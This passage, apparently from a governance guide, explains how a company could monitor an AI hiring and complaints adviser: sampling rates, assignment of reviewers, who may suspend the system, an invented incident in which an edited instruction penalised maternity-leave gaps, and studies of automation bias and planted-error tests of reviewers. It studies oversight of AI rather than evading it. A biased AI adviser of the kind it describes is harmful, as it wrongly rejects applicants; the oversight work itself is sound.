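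Reviewers also need to sample the adviser's work according to how the company uses it. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* describes an experiment in which two models had almost the same error rate on randomly chosen data, 24.7% and 25.2%. When each model was used to pick the best candidates from a pool, one never failed and the other failed every time, because the errors that decided which candidates ranked highest were not visible in the overall average. A hiring adviser can have the same problem. If it scores 200 applicants for one job and the recruiter interviews the top five, a random sample of scores will mostly come from applicants who were never close to an interview. The company should pick some whole vacancies at random and check who reached the top five and who narrowly missed it.

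### How the interval limits the harm

The longer a company waits between reviews, the more harm a new fault can do before anyone notices it. Suppose an edit makes the adviser wrongly deny the €10 payment in ten letters a day. If the next review always caught the fault, a weekly review would stop it after at most 70 letters, a monthly review after about 300 and an annual review after 3,650.

In the weekly sample, 150 of the 200 reviews go to ordinary outputs, which gives about an 89% chance of including at least one of the 70 bad letters. That is good enough for a fault this common, because if the sample misses it one week, it will probably turn up the next.

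For detecting rare breaches, the share of outputs that people read matters more than how often they review them. If reviewers read 4% of outputs, it takes an average of 25 serious breaches for one to appear in the sample, whether the company draws the sample every day or every month. At 20 serious breaches a month, that takes more than five weeks. If reviewers read 20% of the high-stakes outputs, the average falls to five breaches, which takes about ten days at 15 breaches a month. The delay before someone reads the sampled output adds to these times.

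The review interval also affects how many people an unfair pattern harms before it is found. In the invented company's hiring figures, the adviser recommended 50 fewer women in one month than equal rates would have produced. Suppose an investigation found the adviser at fault, and the fault had begun just after an annual audit. At that rate, about 600 women would miss a recommendation before the next audit, compared with about 50 under a monthly analysis.

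A single month's figures reliably reveal only large gaps. With 600 men and 400 women, a difference of 40% against 27.5% is far too large to put down to chance. A difference of 40% against 36% could easily be chance in any one month, and would take about three months of combined figures to stand out. Cumulative-sum charts can combine the figures by adding up small deviations over time. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the company tests one gap every month at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if the adviser is fair. The analyst should therefore treat a significant result as a reason to look further, for example by rerunning saved applications with the names changed.

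### What the company can afford

Reviewing sooner can add very little work. Reading 200 outputs each week takes the same 80 hours a month as reading 800 at the end of the month, and it can reveal a common fault about three weeks earlier. Reading more outputs takes more time, but the company can choose where to add reviews. Reviewing another 200 high-stakes outputs a month would take 20 hours and halve the average number of serious breaches that occur among such outputs before a reviewer sees one, from 5 to 2.5.

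Participants in NIST's workshops reported that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that having a human in the loop adds to that cost. They also said that alert fatigue makes it harder to collect feedback from users, who tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

Reviewers can tire in much the same way. Two people could comfortably approve the company's 1,000 high-stakes outputs, since each would spend two and a half hours per working day reading about 25 of them. If a director then required approval for all 20,000 outputs, the same two people would each face 500 a day and have less than a minute for each one. A person would still approve every output, but the recruiters would have far less time for the rejections that most needed it. The company would do better to limit how many outputs one person approves in a day and to drop automatic alerts that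 rarely reveal a problem.

A fixed budget may also be too small to show whether departures from principle are within the company's limit. Suppose the limit is 3% of outputs. A random sample of 200 contains four departures, or 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. When the plausible range includes the limit, as here, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends reviewing more cases or restricting the system's use. With 2,400 random reviews, the same 2% result would narrow the range to about 1.5% to 2.6%, and the company could be fairly confident that it was within its limit. At 800 reviews a month that would take three months, and the combined figure would mean little if the provider had changed the model halfway through. The company might accept the wait for complaint letters. For rejections, it could have recruiters assess applicants without the adviser until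 it had enough reviews.

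## Who reviews, and who can stop the adviser?

The invented company's 800 monthly reviews take 80 hours, about half of one full-time job. Finding someone with that much time is easier than finding someone who can recognise a breach, has no reason to overlook it and has the power to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, warns that oversight has to be set up deliberately. An organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure.

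### What each candidate can see

Eight kinds of people or organisations could take part, and each has some reason to look away.

| Candidate | Sees well | Tends to miss | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who uses the advice | The facts of the case | Patterns across many cases | Accepting advice is quicker than questioning it |
| Business owner, the manager whose department uses the adviser | Speed, cost and results for the department | Harm to people who never complain | The adviser helps the manager meet targets |
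| Trained overseer | Samples, logs and rates for each group | Local facts that nobody writes down | May have introduced the adviser and want it to succeed |
| Compliance or legal staff | New laws, complaints and claims | Technical causes | May prefer not to have awkward findings in writing |
| Internal audit | Whether reviews took place and anyone acted on them | Faults that come and go between audits | May have helped to design the reviews |
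| Outside auditor | How other companies handle the same problem | Anything the company doesn't hand over | The company pays the fee |
| Worker representatives | What staff say privately, such as that managers press them to accept the scores | Logs and applicants' files | Their own members may be misusing the advice |
| Supplier | The model, its updates and other customers' faults | The company's principles and decisions | Wants the company to renew the contract |

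The business owner may be reluctant to suspend the adviser, despite often seeming the natural choice to review it. Suppose a company's head of recruitment has a target of filling vacancies within 30 days. She knows better than anyone whether the candidates the adviser recommends suit the jobs. But suspending the adviser would probably make her miss the target, so even if she is honest, she has a reason to treat a doubtful rejection as a one-off.

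Legal staff seem safer, and they can review the adviser's advice on hiring and complaints. But at this company they use the adviser themselves for opinions on contracts, so someone else has to review those, perhaps an outside lawyer who reads a few each month.

The supplier can't take over the company's reviews, but the company needs the supplier's help when the fault is in the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) examined leading AI developers' public safety policies and found that about half indicated a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. A company should therefore ask who will investigate the faults it reports before it signs a contract.

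### The three lines

Many organisations already divide this kind of work using the "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association. The first line does the work and manages its risks. The second line provides expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which independently assesses whether the organisation manages its risks properly. A governing body, usually the board, oversees all three.

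The three lines model grew out of practice in finance. A British regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a post on a risk software company's blog. The IIA dropped the word "defence" in 2020 and published a new version on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new version keeps the core structure and covers accountability, outsourcing and overlapping duties more fully.

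The IIA puts support functions such as human resources in the first line, although some organisations count them in the second. The IIA's choice makes sense for a hiring adviser, because the human resources department uses the tool and so can't check it independently.

At the invented company, the division could look like this.

| Line | Role | Tasks | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Audit committee of the board | Sets the limit on departures from principle; hears about every serious breach | Full board |
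| First | Recruiters, complaint handlers and contract managers | Weigh each output, correct or reject it, and report faults | Head of their department |
| First | Heads of recruitment, customer service and contracts | Own the criteria and results for their departments | Managing director |
| First | Technical owner | Logs every change, reruns the reference cases and restores earlier versions | Head of IT |
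| Second | AI oversight manager and two part-time reviewers | Score the weekly sample, compare groups each month and suspend the adviser if necessary | Chief compliance officer, with direct access to the audit committee |
| Second | Compliance lawyer | Follows changes in the law and decides whom the company must notify | Chief compliance officer |
| Third | Head of internal audit | Checks each year that the reviews took place, scores some outputs again and tests the power to suspend | Audit committee |
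| Outside | Independent auditor | Audits hiring for bias, and audits anything that internal audit has helped to run | Audit committee |

The oversight manager's direct access to the audit committee gives her some protection if the managing director dislikes her findings, but it doesn't make her fully independent. The IIA says second-line staff are never fully independent, whatever their reporting lines, because they take part in management's decisions.

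Internal audit is more independent, but to remain so it must stay out of those decisions. In the table, the head of internal audit tests the power to suspend the adviser but doesn't hold it. If he chose the review criteria or ran the weekly sample, he would later be auditing his own work. The IIA bars internal auditors from giving assurance on activities they run or have recently run, and says a qualified third party should do it instead.

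This overlap is common. The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* reports a survey of over 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals, carried out from September to November 2025. Of these, 72% said that their organisation used the three lines model to divide second-line and third-line roles, but 32% said that their head of internal audit also had second-line duties. In 39% of those cases the duties included compliance, or about one organisation in eight overall. The survey covered risk work in general, but if such an organisation gave AI reviews to its compliance team, its head of internal audit could not independently audit them.

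The IIA proposes safeguards, such as clearly defined roles, for people who review their own work. Protecht doubts that these resolve every practical concern, and notes that the IIA writes from internal audit's point of view. Protecht has a point of view too, since it sells software to risk departments, but its doubt is reasonable because a written safeguard won't make an auditor eager to find fault with a review she designed.

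### What makes a reviewer fit for the task

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's AI toolkit, asks for reviewers with appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. It also asks organisations to give them training, a manageable caseload and enough time for each task.

One person rarely has all those qualities. A trainee in the compliance team might have the time and no stake in the result, but the head of recruitment could easily ignore him. A senior recruiter on loan from another office would know the work and command respect, but in six months she would return to a department whose favourite tool she had criticised. The company might do best to pair them and have the oversight manager, who is senior to both, present their findings.

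Reviewers need to understand the adviser as well as the job. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, a law firm's summary of the ICO's draft guidance, says that people who use such a tool to make decisions need enough training to understand its logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A recruiter who doesn't know that scores can vary by a point between runs may treat the difference between 69 and 70 as real.

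The ICO expects reviewers to have the authority to influence senior decisions, and wants job descriptions to show their reporting lines. It also tells organisations to report test results to senior management. If an outside firm does the reviewing, the organisation must still check that the reviews happen at the right stages.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so the ICO asks organisations to log each decision to override the AI, with the reasons, and to have a way to review decisions again if there is "one rogue human reviewer". Suppose one of the company's two reviewers passes every output in March while the other fails 3% of a similar sample. The oversight manager can have a third person rescore some of the March outputs without seeing the earlier verdicts. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation feeds reviewers misleading information to test whether they are really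 exercising judgement. The company could slip a few applications with wrong scores into the recruiters' queue, as long as it removes them before anyone sends a letter.

### Who holds the switch

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI agents, starts with the example of an escalator's emergency button. Anyone present can press it, which suits a danger that everyone can see, but a needless stop can injure riders. The article argues that for AI, someone has to decide who may stop the system, on what evidence, and who is responsible for a stop that fails, comes too late or was unjustified.

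The invented company could let any employee refuse to use an output and ask the oversight manager to look at it the same day. The oversight manager or the head of the department concerned could suspend a whole kind of output. Only the managing director could overrule a suspension, and would have to do so in writing, with a copy to the audit committee.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions. It is mainly about the laboratories that build the most powerful models, but it applies the same questions to companies that use AI in their decisions. The researchers want a named person, because a committee or a job title can't explain its decision afterwards. They also want the date from which the arrangement applies, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested. Until these are in place, they say, the authority to stop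 is "a claim, not a fact". The company's table of roles would not meet the first condition until it gave a person's name, and preferably a deputy's, beside each role.

The paper adds that people who challenge a decision should not depend on it for their pay or promotion. Its model for protecting them is the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the line without being punished. The paper argues from the example of older institutions and doesn't test whether these rules prevent harm in companies that use AI.

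A person who loses nothing by stopping the adviser may also stop it too often. If the company rewarded its oversight manager for the number of suspensions, she would soon find reasons to suspend it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating stops as a score, and think the number of decisions people changed after a challenge is a better measure of control.

Deciding when to stop the adviser is easier if the company agrees the trigger in advance, because staff then don't have to argue about it while they are busy filling vacancies. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025), guidance for British police forces, advises setting thresholds that lead to human review, retesting and a fresh referral to the force's ethics committee. The company might similarly decide to suspend a type of output after one serious breach if there is any sign of repetition.

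### A large firm and a very small one

A large firm can give each of these roles to a different person, but findings may then get lost between departments. Some industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described departments that wanted another department to take responsibility for AI compliance. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature system for coordinating their checks. The invented company needs one register in which every finding has an owner and a deadline.

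Voroshilov points out that much of the guidance on AI governance assumes committees, testing teams and continuous monitoring, which small firms may lack. The simulated 38-person asset manager, for example, had no security function and only a compliance consultant who worked two days a month.

Suppose the same firm's adviser writes 600 outputs a month, with the same invented breach rates as before. That means 12 departures from principle a month and about seven serious breaches a year. If the consultant spends half of her 16 hours reading, at six minutes per output, she can review 80 outputs. A random sample of 80 would include at least one of the month's 12 departures about four times in five, but a year of such samples would include only one serious breach on average. She should therefore spend most of her reading time on high-stakes outputs.

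Somebody who works at the firm every day, such as the managing partner, needs the power to stop the adviser, with the office manager as deputy. If only the consultant could stop it, a fault that appeared the day after her visit might continue for weeks.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes a minimum set of controls for small and medium-sized companies, including a business owner, a technical owner, escalation rules, an incident process, a change procedure and a kill switch. In a company of 38 people, one person can do several of these jobs. The office manager could keep the log, rerun the reference cases and collect complaints. The consultant could keep up with the law, review the sample and train staff. The IIA accepts that one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties.

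Other jobs should stay apart even in a tiny firm:

- The person who edits the adviser's instructions should not approve the edit.
- A manager whose bonus depends on the adviser should not choose or score the sample.
- Whoever took a decision should not handle the complaint about it.
- The consultant should not audit reviews that she designed or carried out.

The last rule means paying someone else, perhaps for one day a year. *SCOR* (2025) suggests that small firms in a region or industry share an ethics board that issues guidelines and reviews compliance. It also suggests that they start with simple checklists or modest annual audits. Sharing a board would cut the cost, but two asset managers who compete for the same clients may not want it reading their records. A paid outsider under a confidentiality agreement is probably simpler.

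### One finding, followed to its end

Suppose in June a reviewer at the invented company opens an application from the weekly sample. The adviser scored it 61 and gave a fourteen-month gap in recent work as the main weakness. The applicant had written on her résumé that she was on maternity leave. A recruiter read the application, agreed with the adviser and rejected the applicant.

| Step | Who decides | What the company records |
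|---|---|---|
| Grade the severity | Oversight manager, the same day | The output, the grade, the reason and the time |
| Suspend or restore | Oversight manager; the technical owner carries it out | What stopped, when, and what replaced it |
| Search past outputs | Oversight manager sets the period and method | The search, the number of cases checked and the cases found |
| Correct the harm | Managing director, on the compliance lawyer's written advice | Each person affected, the new decision and what the company told them |
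| Find the cause | Oversight manager, with the technical owner | The change or failure, the evidence and the repair |
| Test and restart | Oversight manager signs; the head of recruitment may request a restart but not approve it | The version tested, the results and the signature |

The oversight manager must decide at once how serious the fault is and whether it is still happening. She grades it as serious because the company may have rejected someone unlawfully. A quick search of the log turns up eleven more assessments that mention gaps in employment. On that evidence, she suspends the adviser's hiring assessments that afternoon. If the fault had been a letter that left out the €10, the head of customer service would have corrected the letter and the adviser would have kept running.

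She leaves complaint replies and contract opinions alone, since nothing suggests they share the fault. But even a narrow suspension can disrupt other systems, and the College of Policing tells forces to map the effects that stopping an AI system would have on them. At the company, the software that schedules interviews takes its scores from the adviser. If it reads a missing score as zero, the suspension will trigger rejection letters, so the technical owner has to pause the letters first.

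The ICO suggests having a fallback ready and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the fault. Here the fallback is for recruiters to assess every applicant themselves. They already read the 650 or so applications a month that the adviser recommends rejecting. Reading the other 350 would take another 35 hours a month at six minutes each, plus the time to rank the applicants.

Restoring an earlier version would be faster than working by hand, but the company has to know what changed. Its log shows that on 18 May, about three weeks earlier, a recruiter added a line to the instructions telling the adviser to favour continuous recent experience. The technical owner can restore the old instructions in minutes, but not an old model if the provider has withdrawn it. The old instructions might also bring back a fault that a later edit fixed, so the adviser stays off until the company has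 tested it.

The company next has to find everyone else the fault affected. The adviser has recommended about 480 rejections since 18 May. It is safer to score all 480 again under the old instructions, several times each, and list everyone who now reaches the cut-off of 70, because a search for the word "maternity" would miss applicants who left their gap unexplained. Suppose this finds 34 people. The oversight manager also arranges for some applications from before 18 May to be scored with and without the gap. If the gap lowers those scores too, the fault is older than the edit and she must search further back.

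Recruiters who had no part in the original decisions then read the 34 applications, and would invite 20 of the applicants. The vacancy is still open for 13 of them, and the company offers them an interview. Somebody else now has the job that each of the other seven applied for, and the company can't fairly take it back. It can tell the seven applicants that it assessed their applications wrongly, offer them an interview for the next similar vacancy and consider compensation. The remaining 14 would not have got an interview anyway, but the company may still have judged them by an unlawful standard, so the lawyer has to consider them too. She also checks whether the company has a legal duty to notify an authority.

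These letters might invite claims, which may worry the lawyer. But the applicants have almost no other way to learn what happened, and a company that promises fair treatment can hardly keep quiet about it just because nobody has noticed.

The edit explains the adviser's behaviour but doesn't fully explain the harm. Nobody reran the reference cases after the edit, and a rerun would have found nothing because none of the cases contained a career break. Recruiters then read the rejections and accepted the reason given. The company has to test every edit, add career breaks to the reference cases, and retrain the recruiters. The person who made the edit shouldn't write the account of the cause, and neither should her manager. If she followed the rules at the time, punishing her would mainly teach the next person to hide an edit. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have such a review judge how people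 made the decision, including whether they responded to warnings, and not only the outcome.

Before the restart, the company writes 300 pairs of test applications, identical except that one in each pair includes a career break for parental leave. A pair fails if the break alone takes the applicant below 70. By the rule of three, no failures in 300 pairs would mean the failure rate on applications like these is probably below 1%. The oversight manager then signs off on the restart and doubles the number of hiring reviews for a month.

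### Who does this work in practice

The broadest recent evidence comes from the professional association ISACA (2026), which polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security and related fields. Only 36% said that people in their organisation approve most AI-generated actions beforehand. Another 26% said that people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, the closest match to the sampling described here. A further 11% said that people step in only after an alert, and 20% didn't know how their organisation oversaw AI decisions.

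Responsibility was just as unclear. When asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the head of IT or technology and 13% the head of information security, while 20% did not know. More than half (56%) did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* reports that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI.

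Respondents who answered "don't know" may still work at companies that have a process, and ISACA sells training in AI audit, so it benefits from evidence that companies need such training. But these respondents work in audit, security and privacy. If they don't know how to stop the system, a recruiter who notices something wrong is unlikely to know either.

Surveys by the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, are older than their publication dates suggest. Treasury & Risk (2025) reports one conducted in spring 2024, in which 77% of participants' organisations were working on AI governance and 49% of participants said their organisation did not understand its obligations well enough. In the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report*, 67% of respondents whose privacy department had the main responsibility were confident of complying with the EU's AI Act, a significantly higher share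 than among other respondents. This figure measures privacy professionals' confidence in privacy departments and is weak evidence that those departments do the job better.

Studies inside organisations are small but give more detail. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) reports interviews with six German officials from six agencies, only one of whom mentioned an AI governance body with formal authority. Officials often described relations between compliance and project teams as adversarial, because compliance staff rarely took part during a project and then demanded changes before approving it. The invented company could avoid some of this if its oversight manager met the department heads every month, even when she had nothing to approve or block.

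In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. The start-up was already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and one of the researchers was also its AI governance officer. Certification alone did not make the developers aware of what the AI Act would require of each product. In a workshop, they prioritised requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those that served mainly to verify compliance as box-ticking. Recruiters who have to log a reason for every override may well feel the same, although they use AI systems rather than build them. They are more likely to write useful reasons if somebody shows them a fault that an earlier entry helped to find.

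Researchers know little about how people do this work day to day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on human oversight is conceptual or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) cited evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An organisation chart with all three lines filled in is therefore weak evidence that anyone reads the outputs.

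## Do human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

A person can read every output and still miss errors. In experiments, reviewers usually correct some of an AI system's errors and leave others uncorrected, even when they know the subject and have the information they need. A company therefore has to test its reviewers as well as its AI adviser.

### A hiring tool that favours men and Germans

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether professionals would resist an AI system that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The sums represented job performance and the repayments represented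 creditworthiness.

The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" AI judged applicants by age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if they picked people who did more sums or repaid more. About a third worked without AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers warned the generic AI group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the grade each applicant received for being a man or a woman.

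Even when the AI favored one applicant by a wide margin, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and afterwards rated the two AIs as equally fair.

This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women, at least among male professionals. The study's summary reports this reversal for the whole group, but the detailed results show it most clearly among men. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians. German professionals still preferred Germans when they used the fair AI, although it did not take nationality into account.

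Human review did not improve the choices either. With the generic AI, the hiring professionals picked applicants who averaged 59.9 correct sums, about the same as without AI and no better than picking at random. The applicants the AI recommended averaged 64.8, though that advantage may be overstated because the AI was trained on data from the same 528 people. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, concludes that the results showed aversion to algorithms rather than blind trust.

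This contrasts with the résumé experiment, in which people followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Recruiters rarely have to guess from a person's age and income how quick they are at arithmetic, and participants in the Commission's experiment did not have to answer to an employer. The invented company cannot infer from either the 55% or the 90% figure how its own recruiters behave.

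Thirteen of the professionals later gave hour-long interviews. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but a company can easily address both concerns. For example, it could tell recruiters in writing to disregard any score that depends on a gap in employment, and show them each month how some of their decisions turned out.

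### A wrong score with the right answer beside it

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a much easier task. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. The score was always wrong. For some teachers it was too harsh, because four answers were correct and the student deserved 8. For the others it was too lenient, because only one answer was correct and the student deserved 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that either a colleague or an AI had given the score. They had registered their plan for the experiment in advance.

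The teachers then gave their own scores. The table shows how far these were, on average, from the fair score. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Error | Labelled as a colleague's score | Labelled as an AI's score | Effect of the AI label after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off | 0.30 more (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off | 0.11 less (0.63 less to 0.41 more) |

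With harsh scores, the AI label made teachers' corrections worse. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from dividing the adjusted effect of 0.30 by the 1.38 points under the human label. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%. With lenient scores there was no clear effect, but the interval is so wide that the label could have made corrections either better or worse.

The label had a smaller effect than the wrong score itself. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score still ended up 1.38 points off, although they had the list of correct answers in front of them. But review did remove roughly half of the three-point error when the score was harsh, and over a third when it was lenient.

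Harsh errors are the more worrying kind in hiring, because the company never meets the good applicants it rejects.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weaker, because they asked teachers about the grader only after the teachers had marked the work, and teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations. The label's effect on harsh scores was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among the rest. Some of these differences between groups may be due to chance, but the company still shouldn't assume that its keenest users of AI will be its best reviewers.

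Each teacher in the experiment did one exercise, and a charity received 50 cents for each completed survey. Real reviewers have more at stake, but they also get tired and rarely have a list of the right answers.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when a recruiter rejects an applicant because the adviser marked her down for maternity leave. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when a lawyer overlooks an automatic renewal clause that the adviser's contract opinion never mentioned. Both experiments above tested only errors of commission.

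The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Logging a reason for every override, as the ICO advises, adds such work. If accepting a suggestion takes one click and rejecting it requires a paragraph, the form discourages people from disagreeing. A company could instead ask for one line of reasons for either choice.

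Anchoring means that people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. This would explain why so many teachers stayed near 5, whoever had supplied it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people read pretrial case files, some of which included an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

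Reviewers find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare, because they have good reason to expect the next output to be fine. At the invented company, 15 of the 1,000 high-stakes outputs each month are serious breaches, so a reviewer who reads 25 a day comes across one about every three working days. The other 19,000 outputs contain only five serious breaches, so a reviewer reading at the same pace would come across one about every seven months.

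Telling reviewers how reliable the adviser is may add to the problem. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checking financial drafts looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when told that 3% of drafts had errors instead of the true 30%. That reviewer was an AI, so the result is only weak evidence about human reviewers.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that specialists who mostly confirm a machine's diagnoses may gradually become less able to spot its mistakes, though it does not measure this effect. A company can guard against this with little effort by having recruiters assess a few applications a month without the adviser. This keeps them in practice and gives the company independent judgements to compare with the adviser's.

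### Assumptions that often fail

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, disputes twelve common assumptions about oversight. Five matter most for AI advisers at work.

| Assumption | Case that EDPS cites | How it could fail at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | A British health chatbot missed signs of heart attacks | The adviser gives a low score to a foreign qualification it can't interpret |
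| If a person supervises, the decision isn't automated | Police in Durham often followed a reoffending score, though the decision was theirs | A recruiter approves every rejection in the order the adviser lists them |
| Reviewers are able to override | Staff at Polish job centres had too many cases and little guidance, and some managers discouraged overrides | The head of recruitment asks why a recruiter's vacancies take so long |
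| Reviewers want what oversight is for | Australian welfare staff issued wrong debt notices under targets that rewarded volume | A bonus depends on the number of complaints closed |
| A person can make up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's cancer treatment adviser | Managers approve a weak adviser because "someone will check" |

The EDPS chose these cases because oversight failed in them, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often. They also show that many failures have little to do with a reviewer's ability to notice errors. A Polish adviser who saw that the system had put a job seeker in the wrong category might still have left the category unchanged.

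### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation is one of the better-supported measures. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and the EDPS recommends it for tasks that are not urgent. It also lets the company record how the AI changes people's decisions. If a recruiter first writes "interview" and then changes to "reject" after seeing a score of 58, the company can see the AI's influence in the log. Where the first answer was right, the company can count the change as harm.

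Reviewers who decide first can still miss many of the AI's errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos on their own and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught only 44% of these planted errors. Deciding first also takes longer, because a recruiter can't use the AI's score to choose which applications to read closely. The company could reserve the method for rejections and a random sample of the other decisions.

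The evidence for smaller caseloads is less direct. EDPS points to the overloaded Polish job centres and aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias, but neither shows how many cases a recruiter can handle well. More time may not help if reviewers don't know how to use it. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI grader started regrading all the tests themselves. Some later found it more useful to focus on borderline cases and the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. The company could lower the caseload for half its reviewers for two months and compare how many errors each half catches.

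Training is more promising if people practise on real failures. EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. General warnings seem to do little. In the Commission's experiment, professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one even after the researchers told them it might lead them to discriminate. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek study, similarly says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is still developing a training programme, so its results are not yet known.

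*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. But the academy selects its cadets carefully, so their training may not explain the difference. The cadets were about as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice. A course that makes recruiters suspicious of all the adviser's recommendations would lead them to reject good ones.

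Explanations can improve reviewers' decisions or make them worse. EDPS describes a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which easily understood explanations of wrong recommendations made the choices less accurate. In the Commission's experiment, people moved towards the AI's choices even though the screen showed that it gave men better grades. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out. For example, a lawyer can verify a point in a contract opinion in seconds if the opinion quotes clause 14.2 and links to it, while a paragraph about "overall commercial risk" mainly makes the opinion sound better.

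### When people and AI did better together

In the *EduPanel* study, the experts' scores became more accurate after they saw the AI's scores, even though they missed many planted errors. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. These figures may slightly overstate the AI's benefit, because the person who settled the correct scores had also read the AI's comments.

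People seem to add most when they have information the AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence. A recruiter who sees only the AI adviser's summary will struggle to correct it. She can do more if she has the original application and knows that the warehouse manager will accept a forklift licence in place of two years' experience.

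*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports that human oversight made AI-assisted social science more reliable, across 280 runs that three experts judged without knowing how each had been set up. The researchers counted it as a success when a human supervisor refused to approve a flawed study. This is sensible, since flawed work that is never released harms nobody, but a supervisor who refused everything would also score perfectly on this measure. The company should therefore count the good outputs its reviewers block as well as the bad ones.

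### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. EDPS explains that airports already do this by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and telling the screener at once whether she spotted them. The ICO's "mystery shopping" works similarly.

Reviewers at the invented company read 200 high-stakes outputs a month, or 600 a quarter. Suppose the oversight manager adds 20 test outputs over the quarter. She makes each one by inserting one serious breach into a sound output, has a lawyer confirm the breach, and removes the test output before anyone acts on it. The reviewers know that tests take place but not when.

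They catch 12 of the 20:

catch rate = 12 / 20 = 60%

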